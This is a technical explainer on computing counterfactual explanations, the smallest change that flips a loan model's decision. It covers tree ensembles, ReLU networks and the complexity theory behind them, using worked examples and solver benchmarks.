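Our applicant fails all three tests. Each tree alone would approve her after a change of 1, but the ensemble needs two votes, so she has to make two changes, for a total change of 2. Earning 10,000 more would not get her the loan by itself, but it would for an otherwise identical applicant with no defaults, because he already has one vote.

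The smallest change that switches the ensemble's prediction is therefore not the smallest change that switches any one tree's. Feature tweaking, a method Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, looks for changes that switch a single tree's prediction and checks whether any of them also switches the ensemble's. In our example, a change designed for one tree always leaves the applicant one vote short, so the method would find nothing.

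This ensemble is still easy to search because each tree tests only one feature. The votes from the different features add up, so the ensemble is an additive model whose curves are step functions. The greedy method therefore finds the fewest changes. When each tree tests several features, the gain from one change depends on the other changes, and the greedy method fails for the same reason it failed with pairwise terms.

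An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so each region of an ensemble is the overlap of one box from each tree. Three trees with two leaves each give 8 combinations, while a hundred trees with 32 leaves each give 32¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰. Most of these combinations are contradictory, but going through them all is still impractical.

Alternatively, we could cut each feature at every threshold that any tree uses and check the resulting cells. This would work for the lender's three features even with hundreds of trees, but each further feature multiplies the number of cells. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) search only the regions that contain actual data points. This is fast and keeps the answers realistic, but it may miss the smallest change.

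### Writing a logic puzzle as trees

Probably no method is fast for every ensemble. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) supports this with a short proof based on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "a is yes, or b is no, or c is yes". Solving the puzzle means finding values that satisfy every clause or showing that none exist. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all such puzzles.

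The proof turns each clause into a small tree. Our example clause fails only if a is no, b is yes and c is no, so its tree tests a, b and c in turn and has a single path on which the clause fails. With 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path is worth −13, and the tree's other three leaves are worth 1 each. The ensemble adds the values from its 13 trees and approves if the total is above zero.

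If an input satisfies every clause, the total is 13. If it fails one clause, the total is −13 + 12 = −1, and each further failure lowers it. So the ensemble approves exactly those inputs that solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding an approved input, at any distance from the original, would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Approximation doesn't help, because a method that guaranteed a change at most ten times larger than necessary would still have to find an approving input whenever one existed, and so would also solve the puzzle. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that approximation is hard in several settings of this kind.

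Finding the nearest input that the model approves is hard even when other approved inputs are already known, as they are for a lender with many approved applicants. Suppose each feature records whether a street junction has a camera, and each tree checks whether a particular street has a camera at one end or the other. Putting cameras at every junction satisfies all the trees. But if we start with no cameras, the smallest change that satisfies them all is to add the fewest cameras that cover every street. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

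The proof also works without unequal leaf values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version for a plain majority vote. For n clauses, it uses n trees, each voting yes if its clause holds, and n − 1 trees that always vote no. The yes votes win only if all n clauses hold.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that any list of clauses converts quickly into an equivalent forest, but that some forests have no equivalent list of rules of manageable size. A single tree's approving leaves form such a list, which is never longer than the tree. *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) converts a forest into one equivalent tree, but in the worst case that tree must be enormous.

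### Describing the ensemble to a solver

Fast answers may still be possible for the ensembles that people train in practice, as Kantchelian and colleagues note. They use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest changes exactly. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents a more compact program called OCEAN.

OCEAN first describes a route through each tree. For every node v, a variable y(v) is 1 if the changed input passes through v and 0 if it doesn't. Two constraints make the route start at the top and continue downwards:

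y(root) = 1

y(v) = y(left child of v) + y(right child of v)

These alone would allow half of the input to go left and half to go right. OCEAN prevents this with one yes-or-no variable λ for each level of each tree, where 1 means left and 0 means right:

sum of y over all left children of nodes at that level ≤ λ

sum of y over all right children of nodes at that level ≤ 1 − λ

An input visits at most one node per level, so one such variable per level is enough. Parmentier and Vidal prove that every y is then 0 or 1. A tree with five levels of tests needs five yes-or-no variables, whereas earlier programs used one for each of its 32 leaves, plus others for the feature values.

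The next constraint requires the model to output the wanted class. For each class, OCEAN multiplies the value of each leaf the input reaches by the weight of its tree, then adds up the results. The wanted class must have a higher total than any other class.

So far, nothing stops one tree from treating the applicant's income as low while another treats it as high. To rule this out, OCEAN cuts each numerical feature at all the thresholds in the ensemble and gives every resulting segment a variable μ between 0 and 1, which records how much of the segment is filled. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 10 and the trees use the thresholds 5 and 7. An income of 6 fills the segment from 0 to 5, half of the segment from 5 to 7 and none of the last, so the values of μ are 1, 0.5 and 0. The constraints are:

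- No segment is fuller than the one below it.
- If a tree sends the input left at a threshold, the segment just above that threshold is empty.
- If a tree sends the input right, the segment just below the threshold is full and the one just above it is at least slightly filled.

If one tree goes left at 5 and another goes right at 7 on the same feature, the segment from 5 to 7 would have to be both empty and full, so the program excludes that combination of routes. A yes-or-no feature has a single variable, which must agree with the branch taken at every test of that feature. A categorical feature has one variable per category, and exactly one of them must be 1.

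Finally, OCEAN minimises the size of the change, which can be measured as the number of changed features, the sum of absolute changes or the squared distance, with separate weights for increases and decreases. Other restrictions can be added to the program as constraints. In the experiments, for example, age could not fall and sex could not change.

A standard solver then searches by fixing some of the yes-or-no variables and temporarily letting the rest take fractional values. Solving this easier problem gives a lower bound on the size of the change for every answer with those fixed values. If the bound is larger than the smallest change found so far, the solver can discard that whole group of answers. When no groups are left to search, the smallest change found is provably the smallest possible.

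### Solving times and what the answers look like

Parmentier and Vidal tested OCEAN on 20 people from each of eight datasets, using forests of 100 trees with at most five levels of tests. The average time per person ranged from 0.52 to 2.97 seconds across datasets. With 500 trees, even the hardest cases took less than two minutes, while two earlier exact methods ran for more than five hours without finishing.

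One of these was the method by Karimi and colleagues. It writes the model as a logical formula and repeatedly checks whether a counterfactual exists within some distance, halving the range of possible distances each time. On four of the eight datasets, it did not finish within 15 minutes even with 100 trees. The other was an older mixed-integer program, which was slow largely because of its size. For a forest trained on census data, its constraints had 163,605 non-zero terms, compared with 18,330 in OCEAN. When the trees had eight levels of tests instead of five, the numbers were about 3.2 million and 128,000.

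Exact answers matter to the people who receive them because an inexact method can recommend much larger changes than necessary. Feature tweaking's total changes were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as large as necessary, depending on the dataset, and on two datasets it found no change that worked. On data about credit card defaults, its changes were about ten times as large as necessary, and it took longer than OCEAN.

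But the smallest change can also work only because a forest's outputs are fairly arbitrary where it had little training data. An exact search will find any such region that happens to be close. On the credit card data, none of the smallest changes produced an input that looked typical of people with the wanted output. Kantchelian and colleagues found a similar weakness in tree ensembles that recognise handwritten digits. Smaller changes were enough to switch their output than for any of the linear models or neural networks tested.

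Parmentier and Vidal deal with this by adding a second forest to the program. An isolation forest splits data at random until each point is alone. Unusual points end up alone after few splits, so OCEAN can require the changed input to have a long average path through the isolation forest's trees. With this requirement, all the answers were plausible by that standard, and solving took roughly twice as long. The average size of the change on the credit card data rose from 0.03 to 0.56, which suggests that getting a better decision had looked easy mostly because the search could choose unusual inputs.

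### Newer solvers

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which works directly with lists of possible values. Its program, CPCF, records only which interval between thresholds each numerical feature falls in. This loses nothing, because all values in an interval take the same branches in every tree. Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and choosing a leaf limits the intervals that remain possible. If one tree's leaf requires an income above 7, the solver can rule out every leaf in the other trees that requires an income of 7 or less. As in the integer program for linear models, the costs are in a table and can follow any pattern.

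Across ten datasets, the median time per person ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF and from 5.8 to 61.9 for OCEAN. The forests had 100 trees with up to five levels, and the trees averaged their confidence scores. These times are higher than those Parmentier and Vidal reported, partly because they include building the program as well as solving it. Excluding the time to build the program, the two methods were about equally fast, so a lender that can reuse the program for many applicants gains less from switching from OCEAN to CPCF. With a plausibility requirement, the medians rose to between 9 and 43 seconds for CPCF and between 26 and 132 for OCEAN.

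CPCF also came close to the smallest change sooner. Both methods can stop early and return the best change found so far, with a lower limit on how small a change could work, so the applicant can see how much smaller the true minimum could be.

Khouna and colleagues tested a third approach, which Raevskaya and Lehtonen introduced in 2025. It uses MaxSAT, a kind of logic puzzle in which some clauses must hold and others may be broken for a penalty. The strict clauses describe the trees and the vote, and each of the others is broken when a feature crosses a threshold. The penalties add up to the size of the change. With thresholds at 5 and 7, for example, raising our applicant's income past 5 adds a penalty of 1, and passing 7 adds another 2.

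MaxSAT was the fastest method when each tree cast one whole vote, because a majority is easy to express in logic. It was much slower when the trees contributed numerical scores, which need far more clauses. The OCEAN software now includes this approach, and the *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* page in the ocean-py documentation describes an option for each kind of voting in random forests.

Once a solver has found a changed input, every input in the same intervals reaches the same leaves and gets the same output. In the three-tree example, if the applicant is approved after raising her income to 50,000 and cutting her debt to 10,000, she would also be approved with any higher income and any lower debt. Hundreds of trees have many more thresholds, so the range of inputs guaranteed to get the same output can be very narrow. The decision may well stay the same outside that range, but she would have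 to run the model again to find out.

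## Small neural networks: finding the answer region by region

The lender's fourth model is a neural network with two hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of the inputs, a function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

h₁ = max(0, income − debt − defaults)

h₂ = max(0, income − 6)

score = h₁ − 3·h₂ − 1.5

The network approves an application when the score is 0 or more. For our applicant at (4, 2, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so her score is −0.5 and the network rejects her application.

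A unit is on when its weighted sum is above zero and off otherwise. As long as h₁ stays on and h₂ stays off, we can replace h₁ with its weighted sum and h₂ with 0, which gives

score = income − debt − defaults − 1.5

This is an ordinary linear model. Paying off half the applicant's debt adds one point, so she would get the loan with half a point to spare.

If her income rises above 60,000, h₂ switches on as well, and the formula becomes

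score = −2·income − debt − defaults + 16.5

The weight on income has changed from +1 to −2, so each further 10,000 of income now costs her two points.

### Linear regions

The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each unit's condition is a linear inequality, so a region has flat, slanted sides, like a leaf of an oblique tree. But a leaf gives all its inputs the same output, while each region has its own linear formula, so the decision boundary can run through a region.

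Deeper networks work the same way, except that we have to find the conditions one layer at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three units. The first layer outputs max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, −y). Suppose the first two units are on and the third is off. Then x and y must both be positive, and the layer outputs x, y and 0. The weighted sums in the second layer are then y − x, y and 0. If the first two units in that layer are also on, y must be greater than x. The network's output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, which is (y − x) − y = −x throughout the region where 0 < x < y.

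Six units have 64 combinations of on and off, but only seven occur in this network. Stargalla and colleagues also found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Depending on the definition, this network has three to seven regions.

### How far a local answer reaches

The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature rises. Inside a region it equals the weights of that region's formula, so for our applicant it is (1, −1, −1). In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) call the gradient the natural counterpart of a linear model's coefficients.

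The gradient gives the exact answer to a what-if question until the first unit switches, and we can calculate when that happens. If the applicant's income rises by t, the weighted sum in h₁ becomes 1 + t, which stays positive, and the one in h₂ becomes −2 + t, which reaches zero at t = 2. The gradient is therefore exact for any raise of up to 20,000, but it can be badly wrong for larger raises.

| Income | Score predicted from the gradient | True score | Decision |
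|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | refusal |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | approval |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | approval |
| 6.75 | 2.25 | 0 | approval |
| 7 | **2.5** | **−0.5** | refusal |

At an income of 70,000, the gradient predicts approval by a wide margin, but the true score is the same as at 40,000. With her current debt and default, she gets the loan only at incomes from 45,000 to 67,500. A lender who ran the network at 45,000 and told her she needed "at least 45,000" would be wrong.

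The gradient can also be zero where a feature matters. If an applicant has the same debt and default but earns only 20,000, both of his units are off, his score is −1.5, and no small change to any feature changes the score. His income still matters, as it did in the lender's tree, because earning 25,000 more would get him the loan.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this flattening "saturation", and they found a lot of it in GoogleNet, a 22-layer network that labels photographs. They raised the brightness of each photograph from zero to its normal level and recorded the score of the network's top label. For most photographs, the score levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness, so the gradient at the actual photograph was tiny. In a picture of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those areas raised the score from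 0.994 to 0.997.

Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the whole path from a blank image to the real one. The total always equals the difference in score between the two ends. For our applicant's raise from 40,000 to 70,000, the gradient is +1 per 10,000 for the first 20,000 and −2 per 10,000 for the last 10,000. The total is 2 − 2 = 0, the correct change in her score. This method helps divide the credit for a score among the features. For a forward question, it is easier to run the network once at the new input.

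### One small problem for each pattern

The lender's network has only four activation patterns, so we can answer the reverse question by taking each in turn. Within a pattern, the formula for the score and the conditions on the units are linear, so finding the smallest total change is a linear program, as it was in each leaf of an oblique tree.

| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Nearest approved point to (4, 2, 1) | Total change |
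|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | income − debt − defaults − 1.5 | (4.5, 2, 1) or (4, 1.5, 1) | **0.5** |
| on | on | −2·income − debt − defaults + 16.5 | just past (6, 2, 1) | 2 |
| off | off | −1.5 | none | |
| off | on | −3·income + 16.5 | none | |

In the last row, income is above 6, so the score is always below −1.5. The smallest change is therefore to earn 5,000 more, pay off 5,000 of debt, or combine the two in any mix that adds up to 5,000. The four patterns cover every possible input, so no smaller change exists.

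We can also combine the first two rows into a complete description of when this network approves an application:

income ≥ debt + defaults + 1.5

2·income + debt + defaults ≤ 16.5

An applicant can work with these two inequalities almost as easily as with the single one for the linear model. So a simple enough network can give answers that cover a known range, but this becomes harder as the number of patterns grows.

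### How many patterns there can be

Each unit is either on or off, so m units have at most 2ᵐ patterns. For 50 units, that is more than 10¹⁵.

Far fewer can actually occur if the network has one hidden layer and few features. With one feature, each unit switches at one point on a line, and m points cut a line into at most m + 1 pieces. With two features, each unit switches along a line in a plane. The m-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most m pieces, and each piece cuts an existing region in two. The maximum number of regions is therefore 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on as we add units. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) extends this argument to any number of features n, which gives a maximum of

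C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces the formula to Pascanu and colleagues, who took it in 2013 from a theorem of the 1970s about how planes divide space.

A network with 50 hidden units and the lender's three features has at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 patterns. If each linear program takes three milliseconds, a computer can solve them all in about a minute. With 20 features, the same 50 units could have more than 100 trillion patterns.

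*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes Villani and colleagues' method, which lists every region and builds exact counterfactuals from the list. The paper warns that full lists are generally infeasible even for small networks. That is too pessimistic for a network with one layer and three features, but right for most datasets in this field, which have 7 to 100 inputs after coding. The paper also offers a faster version that skips the full list and gives approximate explanations, with a lower limit on the probability that they are accurate.

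### One yes-or-no variable per unit

Most regions are irrelevant to any one applicant because they are too far away or contain no approvals. A mixed-integer program can rule out whole groups of these regions, as OCEAN does with the branches of a forest.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, give each unit a variable δ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Write z for the unit's weighted sum, h for its output, and l and u for the lowest and highest values that z can take. The constraints are:

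h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·δ

h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or less. So the program reproduces the unit exactly. To complete the program, we add the formula for the score, require the score to be at least 0, and minimise the size of the change. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that we can leave out a final S-shaped curve, as with logistic regression.

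The limits l and u strongly affect speed. As with OCEAN, the solver gets its lower bounds by allowing fractional values of δ, and loose limits make those bounds useless. Suppose income and debt range from 0 to 10 and defaults from 0 to 3, so the weighted sum in h₁ ranges from −13 to 10. At our applicant's own inputs, h₁ is 1, but setting δ to about 0.6 allows it to be as high as 6.1. She therefore already qualifies for the loan in the relaxed program, and the lower bound on her change is zero.

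The limits get tighter if we search only near the applicant. If her total change is at most 1, the weighted sum in h₁ stays between 0 and 2, so h₁ cannot switch off. The weighted sum in h₂ stays between −3 and −1, so h₂ cannot switch on. Neither unit then needs a yes-or-no variable, and the network reduces to a single linear formula. One search method that Mohammadi and colleagues propose uses these tighter limits. It starts with a very small distance and doubles it until it finds a change that works, then repeatedly halves the remaining range to narrow down the smallest distance.

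Tight limits take some work to calculate. The quick method considers the extreme values of each input separately. If income, debt and defaults can each move by 1, this gives a range of −2 to 4 for h₁. The method ignores the rule that the three changes together cannot exceed 1, so the range is too wide to determine whether the unit is on. The problem gets worse in later layers. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example whose output is always 0, but the quick method gives a range of −6 to 6. They get tighter limits by solving two small linear programs for each unit, one for the highest value and one for the lowest.

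### Network sizes and solving times

The first exact searches on networks were very slow. MACE, the logic-based method that Karimi and colleagues also used on forests, requires each unit to satisfy either h = z with z at least 0, or h = 0 with z negative. The solver may have to try both options for every unit. On a network with two layers of ten units, the average time per person ranged from 59 seconds to more than 12 hours, depending on the dataset, the measure of change and the required precision. For logistic regressions on the same data, every average was about 25 seconds or less.

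MACE's exact answers for the network can require much less change than copying the nearest person in the data who got the other output. On census data, they reduced the total change by 93% on average compared with that shortcut. On COMPAS, a small dataset about criminal defendants, they reduced it by only 3%.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their mixed-integer programs on networks of the same size. The programs were much faster than MACE and solved cases that MACE couldn't, such as those using straight-line distance on the census data. They were also faster than DiCE, a gradient method from 2020, and found smaller changes. On larger networks, DiCE was faster on the datasets with more features, but its changes were still larger.

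On COMPAS networks of increasing depth, one version of the program returned an answer for 99.1% of people and the other for 93.7%, although in theory both are guaranteed to return one every time. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding errors that build up over many layers.

Rounding matters because the smallest change usually lands exactly on the decision boundary. Our applicant's score at an income of 45,000 is exactly 0, so a tiny error could turn her approval into a refusal. The same problem arises in a yearly contest for network verification tools, which check whether any input in a given region produces an unwanted output. An input very close to the boundary can get different outputs from different software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers now rerun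 every such input in one fixed software environment. If its output misses the condition for being unwanted by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as proof that a rival tool was wrong. A lender can avoid most of this problem by asking for a score slightly above the threshold.

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits for all units on a graphics processor, then splits the problem into cases by whether particular units are on or off. For smaller networks, its developers still use a mixed-integer program with tightened limits, so mixed-integer programming remains close to the state of the art at the sizes that matter here.

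In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested an exact solver on networks with two, four and eight layers of 64 units, trained on four datasets, two of them about credit. With 60 seconds per search, the solver proved that it had found the smallest change in 3,448 of 5,400 searches (64%). At eight layers, it succeeded only in a small, easy subset of cases. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so some cases will probably remain too hard to solve exactly, however good solvers become.

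The solver also proved that four of the people had no permitted change that would alter the output.

Exact methods are fast on smaller networks. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) trained networks with one layer of 16 units and one of 8 on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. Their method finished on all 3,755 predictions they tried, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most.

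However, it answers an easier question. The method starts by letting every feature change. It then fixes the features at their original values one by one, keeping each one fixed if changing the features that are still free could alter the output. Every change that remains is necessary, but a different set of features might be smaller, and the method does not minimise the size of the changes.

In return, the answer covers a range of inputs. In a second pass, the method checks each unchanged feature in turn to see whether the new output is guaranteed whatever value that feature takes. The result has the form "change these features, keep those as they are, and the rest do not matter". For the networks, an answer changed about 2 features on average and required about 21 others to stay the same. For boosted trees on the same data, it also changed about 2 but required only about 8 others to stay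 the same. For our applicant with an income of 45,000, both other features must stay as they are, since a rise in either would lead to a refusal.

### Following the gradient

Gradient search avoids all these steps, but it can go wrong. The lender's network shows how this can happen when the computer minimises the formula Wachter and colleagues used, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Suppose the target score is 0 and only our applicant's income changes, by an amount t. The computer then minimises λ(t − 0.5)² + t, which is lowest at

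t = 0.5 − 1/(2λ)

At that point, her score is −1/(2λ), which is still below the threshold. With λ = 10, she would earn 4,500 more and still be refused, with a score of −0.05. A larger λ shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. Aiming for a score slightly above 0 fixes this, as long as someone then runs the model to check.

The search can also settle on a change that is much larger than necessary. Suppose one of its random starting points has an income of 90,000. The score there is −4.5 and the gradient for income is −2, so the search lowers the income until the score reaches 0, at about 67,500. It stops there because lowering the income further would raise the score above 0, and the squared term penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. The total change is about 2.75, when 0.5 would have been enough.

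For the applicant who earns 20,000, a search that starts from his own inputs never moves, because the gradient of the score is zero there and the only remaining pull is towards making no change. Starting from several points makes all of these failures less likely but does not rule them out.

Failures of both kinds occur in practice. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from the census data, it found no answer for 2 of them, although answers existed. When Ignatiev and colleagues ran the method by Wachter and colleagues on their small networks, it produced a valid answer in 3,357 of the 3,755 cases, or 89%. It changed about 20 features on average, ten times as many as the exact method. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gradient method tries to minimize the total change rather than the number of changed features. But the gradient method was also slower, taking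 4.2 seconds on average against 0.31 for the exact method. DiCE did much better in the same test, giving a valid answer every time in about 0.4 seconds. In a fifth of cases, it changed fewer features than the exact method.

Pal and colleagues measured the size of the change directly, in 9,000 searches on networks with up to 32 layers. They compared their own method, DASH, with nine earlier search methods that offer no guarantee. The best of the nine, a gradient search that repeatedly adjusts how far it may go from the original input, found a valid answer in 94% of cases. Its change was within 5% of the smallest found by any method in only 41% of cases.

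DASH also follows gradients, but allows for their being only locally correct. In each round, it tries changes to single features and uses the gradient at the most promising points to estimate where the decision boundary lies. It then tests those estimates, measuring some of them from the applicant's original inputs, and carries the 16 best points into the next round. After at most ten rounds, it moves the best answer as far back towards the original as it can. DASH came within 5% of the best known change in 95% of cases and typically took 0.06 seconds. Where the exact solver had proved the smallest change, DASH came within 1% of it in 83% of cases.

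Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the size of DASH's lead may depend partly on the settings they chose. DASH also did worse than one of the older methods on images of handwritten digits, where it came within 5% of the best known change in 45% to 61% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the older method. Artelt and colleagues prove that no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the best change on every ReLU network.

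DASH sets the size of its first steps with a quick calculation that also gives a guaranteed minimum for how much a feature must change if it changes alone. Adding up every route from a feature to the output, ignoring the signs of the weights, gives an upper limit on how fast that feature can move the score. In the lender's network, income has a direct route through h₁ with weight 1 and another through h₂ with weight 3, so its limit is 4 points per 10,000. Debt has only the route through h₁, so its limit is 1 point per 10,000. Our applicant is half a point short, so if she changes only her debt, she must pay off at least 5,000, which is exactly the amount she needs. For income alone, the guaranteed minimum is 1,250, but she needs 5,000. The minimum is too low because the weights in h₁ and h₂ move the score in opposite directions, and the calculation treats them as if they moved it in the same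 direction.

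## What complexity theory proves about the ranking

A computer can quickly find the smallest input change that alters the decision of a linear model or a single decision tree, but the same problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles and ReLU networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* uses such differences to define interpretability. One class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question about their decisions if answering it falls in an easier complexity class. Under this definition, one can prove or refute the popular view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks.

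The proofs compare three classes of models, all with yes-or-no features. Decision diagrams are trees whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons are linear models with a threshold. Multilayer networks are ReLU networks of any size.

### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the lender records only whether an applicant earns at least 50,000, whether she owes at most 10,000 and whether she is free of past defaults. It approves her if at least two of the answers are yes. Our applicant's answers are all no. We can ask three questions:

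- **Minimum change:** How few features must change to alter the decision? For her, it is two.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? Any two of hers will do, because two noes already rule out two yeses.
- **Counting completions:** If we fix some features and leave the rest open, how many of the possible inputs get an approval? If she meets the income condition and the other two are open, it is three out of four.

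| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. For minimum change, it only has to run the model on the changed input. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. In a network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason may require going through every combination of the other features. #P-complete problems involve counting the solutions to a hard puzzle rather than finding one. The ranking depends on P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution, and on the harder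 classes differing in the same way. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The table supports the popular view for minimum change, where trees and linear models tie, but their order reverses for the other two questions.

In a linear model, we can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features by how many points each contributes to the current decision. We fix the top k and give every other feature its least favourable value. If the decision stays the same, those k features are enough; otherwise, no set of k features is. A tree has no such ranking, because a feature can be decisive on one branch and irrelevant on another. Finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even if no branches rejoin.

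Counting is easy in a tree because the leaves don't overlap. A leaf reached after three tests covers one eighth of all inputs, so we just add up the shares of the approving leaves. In a linear model, we have to count how many subsets of a list of weights stay within a limit. If the weights are whole numbers s₁, s₂ and so on, and N(i, C) is the number of subsets of the first i weights with a total of at most C, then

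N(i, C) = N(i − 1, C) + N(i − 1, C − sᵢ)

The first term counts the subsets without weight i and the second counts those with it. This calculation is quick when the weights are small whole numbers, such as the points on a credit scorecard, but the table of values becomes enormous when they have many digits. Even then, the count can be approximated quickly to within 1%, or any other margin we choose. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for networks. The disadvantage of linear models in the last row is therefore small in practice.

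*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) adds the question of how many features can change without altering the output. In its example, a company's model rejects only applicants who want both a part-time job and a salary of at least $5,000 a month. An applicant who asks for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary would still be hired even if she asked for remote work and the higher salary. As with minimum change, this question can be answered quickly for decision diagrams and perceptrons but is NP-complete for networks. For a linear model, we start with the changes that move the score least toward the opposite decision and stop before the decision flips.

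### Cameras on a triangle

The proof for networks uses the problem of placing street cameras, which also makes tree ensembles hard. Take three junctions, a, b and c, with a street between each pair. The feature x_u is 1 if junction u has a camera and 0 if it doesn't. The network has one hidden unit for each street between junctions u and v:

h_uv = max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v)

The unit outputs 1 if neither end of the street has a camera, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes if the units' values sum to zero.

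| Cameras at | h_ab | h_bc | h_ac | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **yes** |

One camera always misses the street opposite it, but any two cameras cover all three streets. The minimum change from no cameras is therefore two, which is also the size of the smallest set of junctions that touches every street.

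The same construction works for any street map, with one input for each junction and one hidden unit for each street. A fast method for finding the minimum change in every ReLU network would therefore solve the NP-hard vertex cover problem quickly too. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* gives a more general proof by showing that ReLU units can reproduce any logical formula.

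A slightly larger map shows why the greedy method for linear models fails here. Suppose a central junction has streets to three others, and each of those three has one more street leading to a dead end. The greedy method puts its first camera in the centre, because that covers three streets. It then needs three more cameras for the other three streets, making four. But cameras at the three junctions next to the centre would cover all six streets. The combined gain from several cameras can be less than the sum of their separate gains, because a second camera on a street gains nothing once the street's unit is at zero.

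### Six layers against thirty-six

The camera network has only one hidden layer, so NP-completeness does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To find a difference, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* uses parameterized complexity, which treats the number of permitted changes, k, separately from the size of the model.

This makes sense because people usually want few changes. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are only 4,525 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can try them all. But the number of combinations grows roughly as the number of features to the power k. Some NP-complete problems have a better method. To place at most k cameras, for example, we can pick any uncovered street, try a camera at each of its two ends, and repeat. This gives at most 2ᵏ cases, however large the map. For many other problems, researchers think no such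 method exists, and they sort these problems into levels of difficulty.

The levels used for networks come from circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Higher levels allow longer chains of large gates. By the theorem, finding the minimum change for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore no harder than level 10 for networks with 6 layers (t = 1), and at least as hard as level 11 for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If level 11 is really harder than level 10, the problem is harder for 36 layers than for 6.

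Nobody has proved that the levels differ. The theorem also requires short weights, whose number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, and it separates only networks of very different depths. Networks with 12 layers lie between levels 3 and 16, which overlaps with the range for 6 layers, so the theorem does not rank the two. It is some evidence that depth matters, but gives a lender no reason to prefer two hidden layers to four.

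### Settling for an approximate answer

If the smallest change is too hard to find, we might accept one that is at most twice as large. In the camera problem, we can do this by picking any uncovered street, putting cameras at both ends, and repeating until every street is covered. The streets we picked share no junctions, so every solution needs a different camera for each of them. We place two for each, so we use at most twice the minimum.

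Artelt and colleagues study models with yes-or-no inputs and the total that Wachter and colleagues minimised, which is the squared error plus the size of the change. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can in general guarantee a total within 2 to the power p(n) times the best one, where n is the size of the model and p(n) is any polynomial, such as n². This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which judge an input by the most similar training examples.

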